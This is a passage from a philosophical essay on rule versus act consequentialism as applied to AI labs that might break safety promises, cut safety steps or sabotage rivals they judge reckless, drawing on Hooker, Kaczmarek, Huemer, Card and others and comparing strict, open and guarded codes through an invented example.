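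The record also doesn't show how often labs misjudge their rivals, which was the probability *p* in the earlier comparison of readings. Companies publish assessments of their own models, but they don't publish lists of the times they wrongly judged a competitor reckless. Compiling such a list would require both the lab's private judgment of its competitor and the competitor's own test results.

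## Whether this reading turns rule consequentialism into act consequentialism

Every exception a code makes for labs with reckless rivals brings rule consequentialism closer to act consequentialism. If the exceptions let a lab break a rule whenever that would do more good, the rules would no longer affect what the lab ought to do. Critics have argued since the 1960s that the theory can't avoid this result, and a threat of human extinction makes their objection harder to answer.

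### How exceptions multiply

The collapse objection begins with the fact that rule consequentialists choose rules by their consequences. Suppose the code requires labs to keep their safety promises, but one lab could do more good by breaking a promise. A code with an exception for that situation seems better, since it does more good there and as much good everywhere else. Then another lab finds a situation in which breaking the amended rule would do more good, so the code needs a second exception, and so on.

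In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker applies this reasoning to the rule against stealing. If every shortfall leads to an amendment, the finished code requires exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires. Rule consequentialism would then be pointless, because act consequentialism sets the same requirements in one sentence.

The objection succeeds against some early versions of rule consequentialism, which judged codes by what would happen if people complied with them. On those versions, a lab that breaks a safety promise because of a false alarm isn't complying with an exception for real dangers, so its mistake wouldn't count against the exception. The best rule would then be to break safety promises when, and only when, doing so makes people safer.

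Hooker judges codes by what happens when people learn and accept them, including the mistakes they make. A long list of exceptions is harder to teach, gives would-be thieves more excuses and makes everyone else less sure that their property is safe.

The point about trust applies to labs as well as to thieves. A promise to test a model before release reassures customers, governments and competing labs. But if everyone knows that the promise lapses when the lab thinks badly enough of a rival, it reassures only those who know what the lab thinks of its rivals. Some philosophers have argued that trust would break down in a society where people made every moral decision by calculating the overall good, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. Hooker's reply depends only on the weaker claim that extra exceptions reduce trust somewhat.

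The best code will therefore be fairly short, and following it will sometimes do less good than breaking it. Hooker argues that the prevent-disaster clause doesn't change this, because it applies only when very much more expected value is at stake. Suppose a lab would do 1,000 units of good by keeping a promise and 1,010 by breaking it. An act consequentialist would break the promise, but on Hooker's theory the lab must keep it, because a 10-unit difference is far too small to trigger the clause. The theories disagree whenever breaking a rule would do more good but not enough more to count as preventing a disaster.

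### When a tiny chance is a very large difference

If extinction is at stake, there may be hardly any cases of that kind left. Kaczmarek (2017), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, supposes that at least 10^16 human lives of normal length could still be lived. Improving our chance of survival by 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point, would then have an expected gain of 10^16 × 0.00001 = 10^11 lives, or 100 billion.

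Suppose the prevent-disaster clause permitted sabotage only when it would save at least a million expected lives. With 10^16 lives at stake, a lab could meet that condition by lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion. Almost anything a leading lab does might make that much difference, including hiring an engineer or lying to a journalist about a release date. The clause would then require labs to do whatever reduced the risk of extinction most, and act consequentialism would require much the same.

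Some philosophers think we have no moral reason to create people just because their lives would be happy, and Kaczmarek accepts that his argument won't persuade them as it stands. He suggests that they think instead of a "broken world", in which resources can't meet everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last.

But the problem remains even if we count only the eight billion people alive now. A change of 0.00001 in the probability of extinction amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. A lab could save a million expected lives by lowering the risk by about an eightieth of a percentage point, which is far less than anyone could measure.

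Hooker limits the sacrifices that the clause can require. Kaczmarek argues that this limit fails for existential risk, though he doesn't expect the result to be grim. Ending persistent harms such as hunger would leave humanity better prepared for other threats, so many of the sacrifices would help people anyway. His argument is not a defence of deceiving or endangering others, but a lab that wanted to break a rule could use the same reasoning.

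Stakes of this size also complicate Hooker's argument from internalisation costs. If 10^16 people each had to learn a rule that saved 10^11 lives, the benefit per person would be a hundred-thousandth of a life, or about seven hours out of 80 years. If we count an hour of learning as an hour lost, a rule that took longer than that to learn wouldn't be worth teaching.

An exception about AI races, however, would presumably need to be taught only while there were races. Even if everyone alive today spent 100 hours learning it, that time would be equivalent to about 1.1 million lives, which is tiny compared with 100 billion. The effort of teaching it therefore can't be the main reason to leave the exception out.

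The harm from false alarms is a better reason, because it can grow with the stakes. A lab that races against a rival it has misjudged may itself make extinction more likely. If we multiply the number of lives at stake by a million, we also multiply both the good done by a correct decision to race and the harm done by a mistaken one by a million, so the share of decisions that labs have to get right stays the same.

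This answer works for racing and cutting safety steps, which can add to the danger they are meant to reduce. It works less well for sabotage that would only waste the rival's money if the rival turned out to be harmless. The possible benefit of such sabotage grows with the stakes, but the direct cost of a mistake does not, so the case against it has to depend on retaliation, secrecy and the other effects of a general permission to sabotage.

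Kaczmarek responds to Hilary Greaves's worry that faster development could bring a dangerous technology sooner. He replies that the danger depends on how we make the transition to the technology rather than on how long we are exposed to it. He borrows Nick Bostrom's comparison to a minefield, which doesn't become half as dangerous if you run across it twice as fast. On this view, getting the technology early isn't bad in itself. But the comparison gives little support to a lab that wants to cut safety steps, since those steps are how the lab looks for dangers.

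### Absolute rules and small risks

The code could include absolute rules, such as one forbidding a lab to cause human extinction whatever the benefits, to try to keep tiny probabilities from deciding everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why this is difficult when nobody knows for certain what an act will cause.

If the absolute rule applies to any project with a nonzero probability of causing extinction, it forbids almost everything, because hardly any possibility has a probability of exactly zero. If it applies only when extinction is certain, it forbids almost nothing. The remaining choice is a threshold, perhaps 1%. Then a lab may run a project with a 0.9% risk if the benefits are large enough, and it may run a second, independent project with the same risk. But together the two carry a risk of about 1.8%, so the rule forbids running both. Huemer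 finds this paradoxical, since each project is permissible whether or not the lab runs the other.

We could apply the threshold to the total risk from a series of acts instead. Huemer objects that this would have strange results in criminal trials. One jury might need to be only 95% sure that a defendant was guilty, while another needed to be 99% sure because it had already convicted somebody who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

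A limit on the total risk makes more sense for extinction, because every dangerous AI project threatens everyone, while different trials threaten different defendants. If 50 labs each impose an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe is about 4.9%, even though each lab stayed within a reasonable limit. A regulator could set a total and divide it among the labs, but a single lab couldn't apply such a limit because it wouldn't know how much risk the others had already taken.

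The code could instead limit the risk to each individual. Huemer imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random. The brother has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, and each city contains a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, Joe may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because no resident faces a risk above 10%. An AI code with a limit of 1% per person would have the same flaw, since it would forbid a 1.1% risk to one bystander but allow a 0.9% risk to all of humanity.

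Huemer's solution is to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. If an act is certain to violate someone's rights, that counts against it with weight *W*; if the probability is *p*, the weight is *p* × *W*. Rights can still be important enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

Hooker's sliding scale already fits this pattern, because for any rule, some finite disaster is large enough to override it. But multiplying a harm's size by its probability also lets a tiny chance of extinction count as a disaster. Rule consequentialists therefore seem to escape Huemer's paradox only by letting minute risks determine what labs should do.

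Rule consequentialists can avoid this by separating how they evaluate codes from what the codes contain. They can weigh every risk by its probability when they compare codes, and still find that the best code would have people ignore changes in risk too small for any evidence to support. A lab that thinks sabotage would lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point can't be confident that it wouldn't raise the risk instead. A cutoff would sometimes give odd results for projects close to it, as any speed limit does for drivers close to the limit, but that may be better than having labs act on guesses.

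A cutoff keeps the clause from applying to nearly everything a lab does, but it doesn't settle cases with larger effects. If a lab can reasonably claim that a breach would lower the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points, the code still has to specify whether the lab may go ahead.

### Three codes and a hundred rivalries

Three codes differ on when a rival's recklessness justifies breaking a rule. Under a strict code, it never does. Under an open code, a lab may break a rule whenever the lab itself judges that this would prevent a disaster. Under a guarded code, somebody with access to the evidence and nothing to gain must also confirm the lab's judgment, and the lab must make its reasons public and have already tried the remedies that break no rule.

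In an invented example, there are 100 separate rivalries in which one lab might suspect another of recklessness. In 10 of them, breaking a rule would lower the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points. In the other 90, it would raise the risk by 3 points, perhaps because the rival is safer than it looks or would react by taking more risk.

Suppose labs recognise all ten true cases. Under the open code, they remove 30 points of risk in total, but each false alarm adds 3 points, so ten false alarms would cancel the benefit. The open code therefore does net harm if labs sound a false alarm in more than one in nine of the 90 other rivalries. The experiments on excuses give some reason to expect that labs would exceed this rate, though nobody has measured it.

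Under the table's assumptions, labs sound a false alarm in one in five of those rivalries, or 18 in total, and outside reviewers approve 6 of the 10 true cases and 2 of the 18 false alarms.

| Code | True cases acted on | False alarms acted on | Total change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 0 | None |
| Open | 10 | 18 | 24 points higher |
| Guarded | 6 | 2 | 12 points lower |

The totals add up separate rivalries, so an average is easier to interpret. The open code raises the risk by an average of 0.24 percentage points per rivalry, or about 19 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If we judged the codes only by what happens when labs comply with them, we would ignore the false alarms, and the open code would look best because it removes 30 points of risk.

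On these figures, the guarded code does better than the strict one whenever reviewers approve more true cases than false alarms. Reviewers don't have to be very good at telling the two apart, but they do have to be better at it than the labs.

The guarded code's advantage is also fragile. Suppose that having an exception makes labs more secretive and suspicious, which adds 0.1 points of risk in each of the 100 rivalries. The guarded code then removes only 2 points in total instead of 12. If reviews also take so long that each correct breach removes only 1.5 points of risk, the guarded code is 7 points worse than the strict one. Anyone who prefers the guarded code therefore has to believe that reviews can be reasonably quick and that the exception won't damage relations between labs much.

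Another objection is that the guards make the clause too complicated for a code that everyone has to learn. Kaczmarek answers a similar objection by saying that complex calculations about existential risk belong to institutions, while individuals need only accept a general rule aimed at reducing it. Similarly, people could learn that before they break an important rule because of a competitor, someone with no stake in the matter should check the decision. Laws and company policies could supply the details. The exceptions AI companies have already written show that such details can be written, though none includes all three guards.

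The requirement of publicity would rule out most sabotage, since a lab that announced its sabotage in advance would usually fail. Letting the lab explain itself only afterwards would remove much of this protection, because a lab that expected to win could hope that nobody would be able to punish it.

### How to decide and what is right

An act consequentialist can accept everything in the example and still deny that it counts against act consequentialism. False alarms give labs a reason to decide by a strict or guarded rule, but they don't show that breaking a rule is wrong in the ten cases where doing so actually lowers the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this combination "partial rule-consequentialism", because rules guide people's decisions but don't determine which acts are wrong.

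The two theories are also closer than this suggests. Suppose a lab knows only that it has sounded the alarm and that 10 of every 28 alarms are correct. Breaking the rule would then raise the risk by about 0.86 points on average. An act consequentialist who judges acts by their expected value would therefore say that the lab should follow the rule, even if its alarm happens to be correct.

The disagreement remains when a lab knows that it is in a true case. Reviewers in the example turn down four of the ten. Suppose that in one of these four, the lab has conclusive proof that only someone who had worked on the rival's system for years could understand. Breaking the rule would prevent 240 million expected deaths. An act consequentialist would say the lab should break it, but the guarded code forbids it.

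If rule consequentialists added an exception for labs that really know, many of the labs behind the 18 false alarms would use it too, because they would also have believed that they knew. If even 11 of them did, the exception would do more harm than good. The code therefore has to rely on signs that a mistaken lab can't easily find in its own favour, and an outsider's agreement is one of the few available.

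It is still hard to accept that the lab with conclusive proof would be wrong to act, and critics can fairly call this rule worship. A rule consequentialist can reply that such cases should be rare, since proof that convinces nobody outside the company is seldom conclusive. The code might also waive the review when the danger is hours away and no reviewer can be reached. But if reviewers have looked at the evidence and wrongly refused, a rule consequentialist who accepts the guarded code has to accept the bad result.

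Hooker thinks act consequentialists have to accept something worse, because they answer separately how people should decide, which acts are right and whom we should blame. Suppose that, in true cases, one lab follows the recommended rule, fails to get approval and holds back. Another ignores its evidence, breaks its promises out of greed and happens to lower the risk. If we judge acts by their actual results, the conscientious lab acted wrongly and the greedy one acted rightly. Whether to blame either lab depends on whether blame would do good, so we might even have to blame the conscientious lab for following the rule we gave it.

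Hooker admits that these answers are consistent but finds the combination extremely counterintuitive. He holds that only wrong acts are blameworthy, and that they are blameworthy unless the agent has an excuse. Act consequentialists could agree and count following the recommended rule as a good excuse. They would then no longer blame the conscientious lab, but they would still have to say that it acted wrongly by doing what they advised.

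The two theories can also imply different advice for labs beforehand. Act consequentialists advise each person to adopt whatever way of deciding would have the best overall results in that person's case. A lab whose alarms were correct nine times out of ten might do the most good by trusting its own judgment, and perhaps by keeping quiet about doing so, so that others didn't copy it. Hooker's theory has one public code for everyone, so even this lab would have to go through the same review as the others. The review leads to worse results when the lab is right, but few labs are likely to think they are the ones that need checking.

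### Near disasters

Arneson (2005) asks why the exception should stop at disasters, a question Woollard discusses. If it is irrational and wrong to follow a rule when that leads to disaster, why not also when it leads to a near disaster? Someone who accepts the point for near disasters will face it again for slightly smaller harms. Repeating this step eventually leads to act consequentialism, which permits breaking a rule whenever doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

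The slide into act consequentialism can stop if we judge each new exception by what happens when people generally accept it. Suppose the code lets labs break confidentiality agreements to prevent disasters that would kill at least 1,000 people. This saves 10,000 lives in ten true cases and causes 100 deaths in each of ten false alarms, for a net gain of 9,000 lives. Extending the exception to harms that would kill ten people might save another 1,000 lives in 100 new cases. But smaller dangers are more common and easier to imagine, so there might also be 300 new false alarms that cause five deaths each. The extension would then cause 500 more deaths than it prevented.

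If the code draws the line in roughly the right place, extending the exception to cases just below it would do about as much harm as good, even though the line is vague. A near disaster is then a case in which the harm is serious but a general permission to break the rule wouldn't do more good than harm.

The line is also less strange than Arneson's question suggests, because on Woodard's account an outweighed reason to prevent harm is still a reason. So a lab that keeps a confidentiality agreement and lets a harm just short of disaster happen has a strong reason to regret it and to look for another way to help.

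These replies explain why the code has a line, but they don't fully answer Arneson about a single occasion when someone knows that following the rule will do much more harm than breaking it. Rule consequentialists still have to explain why that person should care about the results of a general permission when nobody else is about to use it.

### The charge of inconsistency

In a well-known example from J. J. C. Smart, a man dying on a desert island makes you promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After your rescue, you realise that a hospital could do more good with the money. If rules matter only because they promote good results, it seems inconsistent to insist on the jockey club when you know that the hospital would be better. This incoherence objection challenges any rule consequentialist whose theory does not collapse into act consequentialism.

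Hooker replies that the theory claims only that consequences determine which rules are best and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim requires each act to have the best results, so the theory doesn't contradict itself when it forbids a beneficial act. Its followers don't need to care most about maximising the good either. They may care most about acting in a way they can defend impartially, and believe that rule consequentialism gives the best account of impartial rules.

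This reply depends on how one argues for rule consequentialism. Hooker concedes that it would be incoherent to start with an overriding commitment to the best results and then forbid the act that produces them. He instead defends the theory by arguing that it does better than its competitors at unifying our moral convictions under one impartial principle.

Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argues that this only moves the problem. He says that either the theory is inconsistent, or it relies on some ultimate moral value other than good consequences and is "desperately unmotivated as a form of consequentialism". Card mainly contends that an act gains no consequentialist value by fitting our intuitions. He also complains that Hooker doesn't explain precisely how the disaster exception fits into the theory, but it fits because, as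 Woodard points out, it makes a code better by Hooker's own test.

Card's main charge only partly succeeds. Hooker can agree that fitting our intuitions doesn't make an act more valuable, since he uses intuitions to decide which theory to believe, not to measure results. If Card means that someone who cares only about good results has no reason to accept the theory, Hooker seems to concede this. The theory is then consistent, but it will appeal mainly to people who already think that promises and similar rules matter.

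That limits the theory's usefulness in an argument about AI. Most people are convinced that you shouldn't break a promise for a slight gain, but they have no settled conviction about breaking one to reduce extinction risk by 3 percentage points. Hooker therefore can't rely on shared convictions alone. He has to show that a principle that handles familiar cases well is also reliable in a case unlike any of them.

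Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, accepts that Hooker has defeated the usual form of the objection but offers another about moral reasons. Suppose breaking a rule would do more good than following it. If we have moral reason to promote goodness, and more of it is better, we seem to have most moral reason to break the rule. Bernard Williams had put a similar thought more bluntly, writing that if you actually see that breaking a rule would be more useful, "surely it would be pure irrationality not to break it".

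The lab with conclusive proof is in this position. It only has to think that 240 million expected deaths are a very strong moral reason and ask what opposing reason could be stronger, which doesn't commit it to maximising the good in everything it does.

Rajczi considers ways to resist. Rule consequentialists could say that things other than the good they use to select rules also matter, or that not all moral reasons come from that good. Woodard gives an account of this kind, in which a rule against breaking promises gives us a reason to keep a particular promise whether or not keeping it does any good. This explains how there can be a reason to keep the promise, but it is less clear that it explains why the reason should be strong enough to outweigh so many deaths.

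Rajczi treats the problem as one of several drawbacks to weigh in an overall comparison with other theories, not as a fatal one. This seems right, because act consequentialism has drawbacks too, including its verdict on the two labs in true cases. But the drawback is larger when the stakes are higher. We can easily accept a theory under which some money goes to a jockey club instead of a hospital, but it is much harder to accept one that raises the chance of extinction.

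### When the rules conflict

The guarded code still needs a way to settle conflicts between its rules. A careful lab may have duties to prevent a disaster, to not impose grave risks on bystanders and to keep its promises, and no act that satisfies all three. Eggleston (2007) argues in *Conflicts of Rules in Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* that Hooker has no satisfactory way to resolve such conflicts.

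Hooker answers that people have to use judgment, especially when neither consideration is much weightier than the other. Someone who has internalised the code will be averse both to breaking a promise and to letting people come to harm, and the strength of each aversion will depend on the details. This is a fair description of how decent people handle everyday conflicts, such as whether to miss a friend's birthday to help a neighbour. Hooker adds that conventional morality is sometimes just as indeterminate.

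But we have reason to distrust the judgment of AI labs. If a lab is allowed to settle the conflict between its promises and the danger its rival poses by consulting its own aversions, the guarded code turns back into the open one. Years of competition may have made the lab strongly averse to losing, and it may not be able to tell that feeling apart from its aversion to disaster.

The alternatives to judgment also have problems. Eggleston mentions a fixed order of priority, like the one John Rawls gave his principles of justice. But if the duty not to endanger bystanders always came before the duty to prevent disasters, the code would need to specify when a risk to bystanders was too small to matter, and it would again face Huemer's three unattractive choices. If labs instead settled every conflict by asking which act would do the most good, rule consequentialism would collapse into act consequentialism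 in just those cases where people most need its guidance.

The guarded code reduces the problem by giving the judgment to an outside reviewer, who has no reason to favour the careful lab's victory over the safety of bystanders. The requirement to publish reasons also lets others notice if similar cases get different answers. Over time, the decisions could build up into something like case law, which would leave less to judgment.

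Reviewers would still need to compare the danger from the rival with the danger from the breach, and they would probably ask which course would leave people safer, as an act consequentialist would. But they could ask this only after the lab had tried every remedy that broke no rule, and the lab would have to accept their answer even if it was sure they were wrong.
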